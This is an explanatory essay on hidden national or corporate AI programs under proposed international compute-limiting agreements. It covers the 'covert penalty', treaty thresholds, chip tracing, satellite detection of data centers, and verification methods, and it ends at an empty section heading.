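# The cost of concealment: how much a hidden AI program loses, and whether hiding makes it safer or more dangerous

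## What a hidden AI program has to do without

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. Researchers who worry about where this leads have drafted international agreements to limit the training of such systems. All the drafts raise the same doubt, that a country could sign and then keep training them in secret.

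Suppose a state reports its large data centers, admits inspectors and cancels its biggest projects. But it leaves one building full of AI chips unreported and staffs it with researchers whose official jobs are elsewhere. This is a covert program, meaning AI development hidden from the parties or inspectors entitled to know about it.

The state hopes to get ahead while its partners hold back, but it can no longer order chips openly, build at full size, advertise for staff or publish, which slows the work. The covert penalty is the extra time a hidden program needs to reach a given capability, compared with the same developer working openly. A longer penalty gives other countries more chance to find the program and respond. It is less clear that the delay also makes the program less dangerous, because secrecy keeps out people who might catch a mistake.

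### What frontier development uses

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that adjusts those numbers until the model performs well. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both need specialized chips. The work these chips do is called "compute", and it is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

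Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100e as 990 trillion operations a second at a standard level of precision. The largest data centers now hold about a million H100e. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of such sites from satellite images and permits, puts SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 1.11 million. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has fewer but uses more electricity, at 1,037 megawatts, about as much as San Diego. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's data have a total capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, including cooling and other overhead, while New York City's demand peaks at 11 gigawatts.

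A hidden program would have to run on a small fraction of this. A site of 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts, and satellites can usually identify an undisguised site of that size, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

Counting chips overstates the disadvantage, though, because an open developer spends much of its compute on customers and a hidden one has none. Progress depends on R&D compute, the part that goes into experiments, automated researchers (AI systems that do research work) and final training runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) includes an illustrative company disclosure in which 66% of compute goes to capabilities research when the company runs at full speed, and 20% when it has agreed to slow down. If an open company has a million H100e and a hidden program has 100,000, all used for research, the raw ratio is ten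 to one. The ratio in research compute is under seven to one when the company runs at full speed, and two to one when it has slowed down.

Developers can make up for having fewer chips with better methods, which let them reach the same capability with less computing power. Scher and colleagues use a rate of threefold a year for this algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold, by comparing how training compute relates to the length of the tasks that models can complete in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. These rates are averages, and a single invention can bring a larger gain. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold by one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

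Effective compute is the computing power used in training, weighted by the efficiency of the training methods. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a training run three years from now would have 27 times the effective compute of a run of the same size today. A hidden program with a fixed stock of chips therefore still advances, as long as better methods keep reaching it.

Concealment restricts a program's chips more than its other resources. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that compute is a physical asset and so easier to control than data or algorithms. Its supply chain is also narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced processors, and that only ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced ones. The power the chips use also reveals their location.

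Staffing is a smaller but real obstacle. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblower programs. Data and published methods are easy to obtain, because a hidden team can copy them without publishing anything itself.

How much published research a hidden program can read depends on the agreement. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances toward superintelligence, by which they mean AI so far beyond human ability that it could destroy humanity. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a 2026 proposal written as a scenario, would instead make all AI research public so that countries could see what their rivals were doing. A covert program could then read that research too, and would mainly lack chips.

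### Slower than what

People who call a hidden program "years behind" often don't say what it is behind. In a hypothetical case, a state would need two years to build an AI that can replace a top AI researcher if it worked openly, and five if it hid the program. Its covert penalty would be three years.

Now suppose the declared developers, held back by the agreement, will take ten years to get there. The hidden program is then five years ahead of them, and that lead determines whether cheating is worthwhile. Suppose also that with no agreement the fastest company would have got there in one year. Cheating has then undone part of the agreement's delay, but the world still has four more years than an unrestricted race would have given it. The same program can therefore be slowed greatly by hiding and be far ahead of the declared developers, while the agreement still provides a worthwhile delay.

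The delay caused by hiding is a little hard to isolate, because an agreement that restricts research everywhere also reduces the published work a hidden team can borrow. Part of the team's delay would therefore exist even if it weren't hiding.

In the economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a pause by the leading country also slows the country behind it. The follower starts six months behind and takes twelve months to catch up after the leader stops. At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help shrinks as the gap closes.

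Gan therefore distinguishes three quantities that people usually lump together as a "lead". The capability gap is the distance between the two countries on a scale of ability. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower will need to catch up.

The time needed to close a capability gap can shrink even when the gap itself stays the same. This happens during a pause that both countries respect, because both keep installing chips. In Gan's calculation, a follower that broke the pause on the first day would need twelve months to reach the frozen frontier, while one that waited two years would need only 5.7 months. The inputs are assumptions chosen to match a scenario, and the follower has a whole country's research capacity, which a program hidden in one building would not. The figures therefore don't apply to a small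 covert program, but waiting would also shorten its catch-up time if its own stock of chips kept growing.

### Who hides, and from whom

A state hiding an AI program from its treaty partners has the most means of concealment. It runs its own customs service and security agencies, and it can decide what inspectors see. But the inspectors, foreign intelligence services or any of its own people who talk could expose the program.

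A company hiding from its government has none of that protection. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government must not permit forbidden training by anyone in its jurisdiction, and it must halt and report any such run it discovers. A government might prefer to ignore the run, but its partners would then regard the state as hiding it too.

A company that has finished a model and simply not released it is practicing ordinary commercial confidentiality, as long as no law or agreement obliges it to report the model. From outside, this can be hard to distinguish from a hidden program. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, observe that a model kept secret for internal use is harder to monitor than one on the market. An agreement can also turn such confidentiality into concealment. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the duty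 to report applies before a training run begins, whether or not anyone ever releases the model.

A developer could also violate the rules without a secret building, by misusing chips that inspectors already know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalog of 28 ways to check compliance, therefore treats the search for covert projects separately from the monitoring of declared organizations and chips. A country that never signed the agreement and builds openly is not running a covert program. Scher and colleagues would respond with export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, action to disrupt the work.

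### What the proposed agreements would forbid

Most proposals with definite limits rely on a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which an agreement requires reporting, monitoring or prohibition. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors halting the race to superintelligence, say they would rather limit what a model can do. Compute is used as a stand-in because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, but developers can count the operations in advance.

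Their draft, the strictest, bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in summer 2025, took about three times as much compute as the ban allows. The low limit leaves a margin for algorithmic progress.

By then, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the threshold, and many of them were free for anyone to download. No treaty could recall those, so the draft treaty bans further training (post-training) on them above 10²³ FLOP.

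The draft also requires that, within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, every cluster of more than 16 H100e be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running at full capacity, they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and, by the same arithmetic, two years to reach 10²⁴. Smaller sets may stay where they are as long as nobody networks them into a larger cluster. The draft presumes that any unauthorized development over the limits aims at superintelligence, so a violator could not plead harmless intentions.

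Other proposals are looser. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set numerical thresholds, while the other four concentrate on verification and leave the numbers open. One of the four with thresholds is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The other three, all from 2025, are Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Building the Pause Button*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table's conversions to H100e are approximate.

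| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Computing speed banned above | Computing speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | not set | 16 H100e |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | not set | not set | not set |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP a second (10,000 H100e) | 10¹⁷ FLOP a second (100 H100e) |
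| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP a second (100,000 H100e) | 10¹⁸ FLOP a second (1,000 H100e) |

The compute limits in the strictest and loosest bans on training differ by a factor of a thousand, which affects how large a hidden program must be to break them. At its full rated speed, which real training runs do not reach, a concealed site of 10,000 H100e would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day but would need over three years to pass 10²⁷. A low limit catches dangerous work earlier, but much smaller sites can break it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the limit is lowered.

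An agreement can allow AI development to continue under limits instead of banning it permanently. In *Plan A*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Companies in several countries then scale up slowly, where the others can see what they are doing, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. Any such deal depends on checking what data centers compute. Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify such rules in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort.

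No such agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues said the political will for their own draft did not exist. But later, in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that took up the letter the same year, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures, which is well short of a treaty. Without an agreement to violate, there is no covert program in this sense to measure, so estimates of the penalty have to come from models and from older secret programs in other fields.

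## Three views on driving AI development underground

Almost everyone who writes about restricting AI accepts that somebody might keep developing it in secret, but they disagree about how much that would matter. Some think a covert program would be so short of chips that an agreement would gain the world years even if nobody caught the cheater. Others think that hiding hinders a program only slightly and will hinder it less every year. A third group cares less about the program's speed than about who would run it, because they expect a ban to leave the most advanced work to the people least likely to be careful.

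### Starved of chips

The AI Futures Project based its *Plan A* scenario on the expectation that hidden programs will be slow. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence by ten years. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, only delay it until the world is ready.

The reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. A developer with more R&D compute advances faster.
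2. Inspectors can account for almost all existing chips and almost every new one.
3. A hidden program can copy ideas from outside but not chips, and the ideas won't make up for the missing chips.
4. A hidden program therefore needs many years to reach a dangerous capability. An agreement that achieves its purpose within those years is worth having, even with a partner who cheats.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains this in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), speaking only for himself. He starts with the United States and China each assuming that the other will cheat as hard as it can. Under the plan, the two countries would take joint control of new chips, locate the old ones and move both into data centers that each side can audit. The two governments can put pressure on nearly every company in the chip supply chain, and sales records can be used to find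 most of the chips outside the largest data centers.

Alexander allows for a hidden remainder of about 1.5%. He reports the group's calculation that a military program using it would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. In the scenario, the two countries spend that decade training AI systems about as able as the best human experts, keeping them in guarded data centers and setting them to work on the safety of later systems. The deal can survive some cheating as long as the cheater takes longer than this work does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, similarly says in an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox that a program running on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the transparent ones.

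The scenario is also designed to widen the gap between declared developers and hidden programs. Declared developers progress mainly by adding chips, which a hidden program can't copy, and the agreement holds back algorithmic progress. In a follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, the group acknowledges a risk in this approach. If the deal collapsed, the owners of the extra chips could quickly use them to build more powerful AI, which is why the researcher Tom Davidson calls the chips "dry tinder". The group is also much more worried about covert programs if the deal starts when an intelligence explosion is well under way. Its members had differing intuitions about covert programs while they were writing.

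The treaty team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a post answering the objection that China would cheat on a halt. The team agrees that some chips would escape detection, but expects inspectors to find most existing chips and effectively all chips made later. The hidden stock would then shrink as chips broke, though the team knows of no good estimate of how fast they break.

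MIRI would also restrict research. American and Chinese auditors would work inside AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. For any training run on declared compute above 10²² FLOP, inspectors would check the code against a list of approved methods. A hidden team could still think up a new method, but it couldn't use declared chips to test it at scale.

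The rest of MIRI's case is about deterrence. A government may decide not to cheat because the project would probably fail, or because it fears the punishment. MIRI expects leaders who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone to take extreme measures, up to destroying another country's AI infrastructure if that country refused to prove it was complying. But a government that shared this belief would have little reason to build superintelligence in secret, so the threat matters most against governments that aren't afraid or think they can manage the danger. Deterrence also depends on detection, since other countries can't punish a program they haven't found.

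### Cheaper to hide every year

Alexander accepts that countries that distrust each other can no longer make this kind of deal once someone can train a dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He expects it to take decades to reach that point. Others think that developers can already hide a program without losing much, or soon will be able to.

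Their argument combines several trends. Better methods and chips reduce the cost of reaching a given capability. Developers are learning to train one model across several sites, which removes the need for a single enormous building. Knowledge spreads through papers, released models and people who change jobs, so a hidden team gets much of it without doing the research itself. If these trends continue, the covert penalty keeps shrinking, and inspectors have to become increasingly intrusive to enforce the same limit.

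Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, made a large part of this argument in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024). He was attacking domestic regulation, including a California bill that the governor had vetoed, rather than a treaty, but the difficulty with thresholds is the same. He writes that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters when OpenAI launched it in March 2023, and that 18 months later models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks. If a legislature fixes a threshold, capable models will therefore soon fall below it.

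The example is a little less dramatic than it looks. A model with 225 times fewer parameters doesn't necessarily take 225 times less computing power to train, because developers can train a small model on more data to compensate. The example also concerns a capability that the leading companies had already passed. Falling costs can bring a hidden program to last year's frontier without bringing it any closer to this year's. If an agreement has frozen the frontier, though, falling costs can bring a hidden program all the way to it.

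Ball's other worry was training across several data centers. Rules that make data centers identify their large customers usually count the computing power used at one facility, so a run divided among several could fall below the limit at each. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is less vulnerable to this because its limit of 16 H100e for undeclared clusters would cover most useful pieces of a divided run. Dividing a run helps a cheater more when the sites are secret.

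Ball didn't know how many sites could take part in a training run, how far apart they could be or whether different kinds of chip could work together, and he thought training on millions of home devices was unlikely. He still expected progress because nearly everyone wants it. Large companies have sites all over the country and can't get enough electricity at any one of them. Universities and startups would like to pool the few chips they have, and Chinese developers need to get more out of theirs because of American export controls. Dishonest developers will also be able to use any improvements that result.

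Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause gets harder to enforce as chips become cheaper and smaller. If the same money keeps buying twice as much computing every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, it will buy 16 times as much after ten years. A hidden program gains from this only if it can get the newer chips. Under MIRI's plan, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data center. If that worked, the program would have only old chips.

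The hardest case for any chip-based agreement is the sudden discovery of a much more efficient method. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one critic predicted that researchers who are free to publish will probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centers would then protect nobody. Another participant thought this unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. That figure matters because a program with a small site would gain little from a method that pays off only at large scale.

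MIRI cites early research that is less favorable to its case, which found that about two-thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing speed to develop and test than 16 H100s provide. MIRI replies that many such ideas still need a large and expensive test before anyone can rely on them. It also thinks a research ban would be harder to verify if AI systems could do research by themselves.

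People who think a hidden AI program would lose little disagree about policy. Ball compares attempts to control AI to the "War on Drugs" and argues that they drive development underground, leaving governments with less control than before. He wants governments to prepare society for AI instead. The critic of *Plan A* concludes that governments should restrict much more, including what researchers may publish. The critic argues that most advances so far came from laboratories sharing their discoveries, as Google did with the transformer, so cutting off that exchange would slow everyone.

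However, secrecy rules would not keep efficient methods from the American and Chinese governments, which are the most able to cheat. The critic would station Chinese researchers in American laboratories and American ones in Chinese laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of any very efficient method, and each could run it without the other knowing. The AI Futures Project itself objects that restrictions on publishing would make it harder for the public to judge how risky AI is and whether a developer's safety arguments hold up.

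### Who carries on when others stop

Belrose was head of interpretability, the study of how models work internally, at the research group EleutherAI. Her main concern was alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. She thinks researchers learn to do this by watching a model misbehave, correcting it and trying again. In her view, a pause would confine them to models they already understand fairly well, while other people went on building stronger ones.

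The argument about hidden programs is that some developers will ignore any restriction, while those who obey it tend to be more cautious. Developers who continue in secret also have fewer outsiders to catch their mistakes. The first developer to build a dangerous system is then more likely to be careless, so the restriction may increase the risk even though it delays development.

Belrose expected illegal laboratories to appear inside the pausing countries and use hardware abroad. She also expected the least safety-conscious researchers to work for companies in countries that hadn't paused, perhaps remotely, and those countries' governments to invest heavily while they had the chance. She wrote that illegal laboratories would "presumably" care less about safety, but gave no evidence from laboratories that had worked in secret. Many of her predictions assume that some countries would not pause,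 because she considered a worldwide pause very unlikely.

One reader replied that the strictness of the limit matters a lot. If dangerous AI takes a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, a ban above 10²³ would be easy to evade and would let countries outside it take the lead. A ban above 10²⁸ would still delay dangerous AI, and few developers could break it unnoticed. The reader concluded that a pause should have a high ceiling, but admitted that nobody knows where the danger begins. By that standard, the ceiling of 10²⁴ in the draft by Scher and colleagues is very low.

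In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong, including work moving underground or to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. Even if everyone followed the rules, an exemption for national security might shift development from companies to the military, with less openness and "perhaps less competent alignment efforts". An international pause could also create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did.

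Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, but they matter for the mathematical model in the same paper, which estimates how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. During the wait, people go on dying of causes that superintelligence might cure, but safety research gradually lowers the chance that the launch ends in catastrophe. If a pause moves the leading work to places where safety research is worse, that chance falls more slowly and there is less to gain by waiting. For many settings of the model, Bostrom favors developing the capability quickly and pausing briefly before using it fully.

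The campaign group PauseAI accepts part of this criticism. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* concedes that a ban could push development underground, and that a rogue actor, possibly a state, might then be the first to reach superintelligence. It calls this "likely to be a bad outcome". PauseAI replies that governments can detect at least some secret projects by tracking chip sales, and that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control enough of the supply chain to keep chips from uncooperative states. It argues that non-state groups probably couldn't gather the resources in secret until at least ten years after the big companies could have built such an AI, and that without legal customers they would have less money to make from trying.

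This reply is more convincing about criminals than about governments. The ten-year estimate covers only non-state groups, but the concession also covered states. A government doesn't need customers to justify a military project. MIRI also notes that China is developing its own chip supply chain, so the three countries' control of supply would not be enough to stop it. Most importantly, the reply addresses whether a hidden program would succeed and how soon, but gives no reason to think it would be careful.

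PauseAI has an answer to Belrose's point about trial and error. It would let regulators approve some larger training runs if developers could show the runs were safe, so that alignment research could continue on stronger models. That would help researchers who work openly, but they still couldn't examine what a covert program had built.

As a partial remedy, MIRI has considered letting international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as they think a cheater might have. This would give the authorities some idea of what a hidden program could do. MIRI is undecided whether the project would be sensible security testing or would mean building dangerous AI to learn whether somebody else could.

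### The comparison with nuclear inspections

David Manheim, who argued for a pause in the same 2023 debate as Belrose, wanted a multilateral agreement covering countries and international companies. Many of Belrose's predictions would not hold under such an agreement, because researchers and money would have no permissive country to move to. The agreement would still have to survive cheating by its members.

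One reader of Belrose's essay expected every government to claim compliance and secretly break the rules, with the United States never auditing its secret national laboratories and China never checking anything. The reply cited nuclear nonproliferation as a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into countries' nuclear facilities under a system that governments set up during the Cold War, when they trusted each other very little. If a country such as Iran throws the inspectors out, others assume that it wants a bomb and respond with sanctions, airstrikes or the threat of war. A government considering whether to cheat on an AI agreement would also know that its rivals would stop complying if it did.

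The comparison with arms control shows that rivals can agree to intrusive inspection when they are frightened enough, but it is a weaker guide to concealment. Expelling inspectors is public, so a government with a covert program would let them stay, show them the declared sites and work somewhere else. Inspection deters this only if inspectors or foreign spies have a fair chance of finding the hidden site. Belrose also doubted that arms control was a good guide. She expected advanced AI to be more useful than any weapon that countries have agreed to give up, and thought governments would behave as they did when they raced to build the first nuclear weapons.

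MIRI relies on the nuclear comparison too. A reader asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from buying up chips that the agreement had made useless and hiring researchers who had lost their jobs. MIRI answered that the chips would keep their value, because owners could still run today's models on them under monitoring. It added that governments would pursue smugglers as they do with weapons of mass destruction, and that few people have the necessary skills. The nuclear precedent therefore gives some reason to expect hidden AI programs to be rare and slow, but no direct reason to expect them to be safe, because inspectors look for forbidden work and can't improve the safety of work they never see.

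### Slow and dangerous at the same time

Belrose argues that hiding will get easier and that hidden developers will be careless. Either claim could be true without the other.

The hypothetical state described earlier needs two years in the open and five in hiding. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI if it works openly, and a 30% chance if it hides, because nobody outside would check its work. Hiding would then delay the program by three years and triple the risk of losing control if it succeeds. But a hidden program might instead lose only a few months and employ excellent safety staff.

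Whether the slow, careless program is the bigger threat overall depends on what other people do with the three years. If they have a 75% chance of finding and stopping it, the chance that it ends in disaster is a quarter of 30%, or 7.5%, which is lower than for the open developer. If they have only a 50% chance of stopping it, the chance of disaster is 15%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a long delay can compensate for carelessness if others are likely enough to detect the program and stop it.

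Supporters of *Plan A* can therefore agree that secrecy is bad for safety and still favor a deal, and they partly do agree. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, one purpose of the plan's open research is to expose dangerous practices. A covert program would avoid that scrutiny.

How long a hidden program would take depends on how much computing power a country can hide and how well the program can use it, especially if the chips are spread across many small sites. It also depends on which methods and models leak in from outside, and on who would agree to work there. How dangerous the program would be depends partly on those people and on how carefully they would work if nobody outside could check.

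## How much computing power could stay hidden

Nobody has measured how many AI chips a determined government could hide, but investigators can put limits on the number in two ways. They can trace chips from the factory to their owners, which limits the hidden total to the chips they can't account for. They can also limit how many hidden chips could be in one place by searching for data centers, which need electricity and cooling and employ people who might talk.

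### Following chips from the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten use counts by Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace much of this remainder. That would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, roughly 5% of the total, and they treat a million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest cluster anyone could be hiding.

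The ceiling is more reliable for smugglers than for governments. A sales record names the buyer but may not show where the chips ended up. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the world's chips, about three million, to a site, so more than 12 million had a known owner but no confirmed address. An honest owner can show inspectors where its chips are, but a company helping its government's secret program might report fewer than it had. The unreported chips would be among the 15.7 million that the ceiling treats as accounted for. Inspectors would therefore have to compare sales records with the chips installed when an agreement began.

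Owners also rent chips to other people, sometimes in other countries. Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling counts chips physically moved into China but not the overseas computing that Chinese customers rent.

The 15% figure is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and it has probably risen since. The sites now in Epoch AI's data have several times the capacity that three million chips would need. But this kind of research will still miss some sites. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news reports, rumors or existing databases, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Its estimates for the sites it finds are also imprecise. A site's true cooling capacity can be double or half what Epoch AI's model gives, depending on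 fan speed. An outsider could easily miss that a declared building held 50% more chips than its owner had reported.

These counts go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 finding that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, total computing power two years ago would have been about a seventh of today's. A government that started hoarding chips early would draw on a much smaller stock, and its hoard would become a smaller share of the world's compute every year.

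### Finding the buildings

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large data center needs cooling equipment outside the building. That equipment is the main way to tell a data center from a warehouse in a satellite picture.

A site of 10,000 H100e usually sheds this heat with tall cooling towers on the ground or large water-cooled chillers. The building can be as small as 2,000 square meters, and small buildings rarely have such equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site of 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers, which are also found on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site of 100 H100e fits inside a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

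The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusions for each size.

| Size of site | Approximate power | If nobody disguises it | If somebody deliberately hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Satellites can detect it | Difficult to hide, but inspectors couldn't rule it out |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Satellites can usually detect it | Inspectors couldn't rule it out |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
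| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive outside | Nothing distinctive outside |

Electricity records are also less useful for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A utility would notice a customer that drew 10 megawatts day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do that too. A site that drew 0.1 megawatts would be one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States alone.

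A government can obstruct some of these searches by closing its airspace to survey aircraft or refusing to share utility records, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in those records. Satellite searches don't require permission, so Koopmanschap and Barten would use them as a first filter and check the results by other means.

The evidence on what satellites can detect is thin, however. It comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built in 2025 to recognize data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four of the smaller ones. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Four is also a very small sample, since a classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about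 one time in sixteen.

Clymer could test the classifier only on known data centers, which presumably nobody had disguised. False alarms are also a problem. If a country had a million buildings to check and a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 10,000 to investigate.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 H100e limit rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites with unpublished methods. Deliberate concealment could raise the limit, but researchers have hardly studied its effect.

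### How much China might obtain

The AI Futures Project made a more specific estimate for *Plan A*. It assumes that, one year before the deal, China starts a competent effort to divert chips from legal or declared channels to an unauthorized user, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. The group thinks there is an 80% chance that China would then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

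Several other numbers quoted from the same analysis seem to conflict at first. They are easier to compare against the scenario's world total of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029.

| Figure | Amount in H100e | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Range that China could acquire | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% |
| Median amount, before accounting for detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
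| Hidden program in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Remainder if inspectors locate 98.5% of chips | 3 million | 1.5% |

The median is an estimate of what China might obtain, while the 500,000 is what one branch of the scenario assumes a program has. The 98.5% comes from Alexander's summary in *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5% is slightly above the top of the group's range, so it makes more sense as a cautious round number than as the expected amount.

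The percentages also depend on the date. If compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, 200 million H100e would become 300 million in about five months, and the median of 1.5 million would then be 0.5% of the total.

The choice of figure also affects how long a hidden program would take. Alexander applies the group's estimate of more than a decade to a program with the remaining 1.5%. But the AI Futures Project explained the program's slow pace by comparing its 500,000 H100e with the world's 200 million. A program with 3 million H100e, or 1.5% of the world's total, would have six times as much compute as the one in the scenario and might need less than a decade.

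The world total in the scenario is plausible. If each of today's 20.2 million chips counts as roughly one H100e, growth of 2.6-fold a year would bring the total to 200 million H100e in a little under two and a half years. The diversion estimate is harder to check because it forecasts a situation that has never occurred. It also depends on the United States having prepared well.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave about a million chips unaccounted for, or about 5% of the world's stock. This is a larger share than the AI Futures Project's estimate, but the two don't conflict because they measure different things. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure covers every chip that outside researchers might fail to trace, whoever has it, while the AI Futures Project estimated how much one country could hide from a rival that was actively looking.

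### Witnesses, payments and inspections

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how countries use thousands of chips over several months. Three are technical. Chips could keep records of their own activity, network taps could copy the data that passes between chips, and sensors could measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

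The technical methods are most useful at data centers that inspectors already know about. A power meter may reveal that a declared data center is doing more computing than its owner admits, but inspectors can't install one at a site they haven't found. The methods that rely on people can also expose a secret site, and governments could start using them with little preparation, whereas many of the technical methods still need devices that nobody has built or thoroughly tested.

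Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well any of the three personnel methods works. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Interviews may turn up contradictions, unless the staff can lie convincingly. Better lie detectors might help, but a government could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's consent, but other countries may find it hard to verify the agencies' reports.

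Several uncertain methods can be fairly effective together. If each of the three methods had a 40% chance of exposing a site and they worked independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 78%. In practice they would not be fully independent, because a government that chose only very loyal staff would make both whistleblowing and interviews less likely to work.

Business records are another source of evidence, and a cheating government doesn't control the ones held by foreign sellers and shippers. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report from the American nonprofit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. It also traces the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. China could stop publishing its own records, but it would have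 more trouble suppressing those of its neighbors.

*AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes a permanent system for this kind of search, modeled on banks' anti-money-laundering (AML) checks. It mentions a tool that some Ukrainians built to estimate their country's computing capacity from a government procurement website. Koopmanschap and Barten found financial intelligence in only two of the eight proposals they compared, while five protect whistleblowers and six include challenge inspections, in which one party can demand to see a place it finds suspicious.

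Challenge inspections make the other evidence more useful. A chiller plant on a satellite picture or a large unexplained payment proves very little, but either could justify a visit. The suspected government might refuse to let the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues point out that such a refusal counts as a sign of cheating in nuclear nonproliferation, and that an AI agreement could make it a violation in itself.

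### Staying hidden for years

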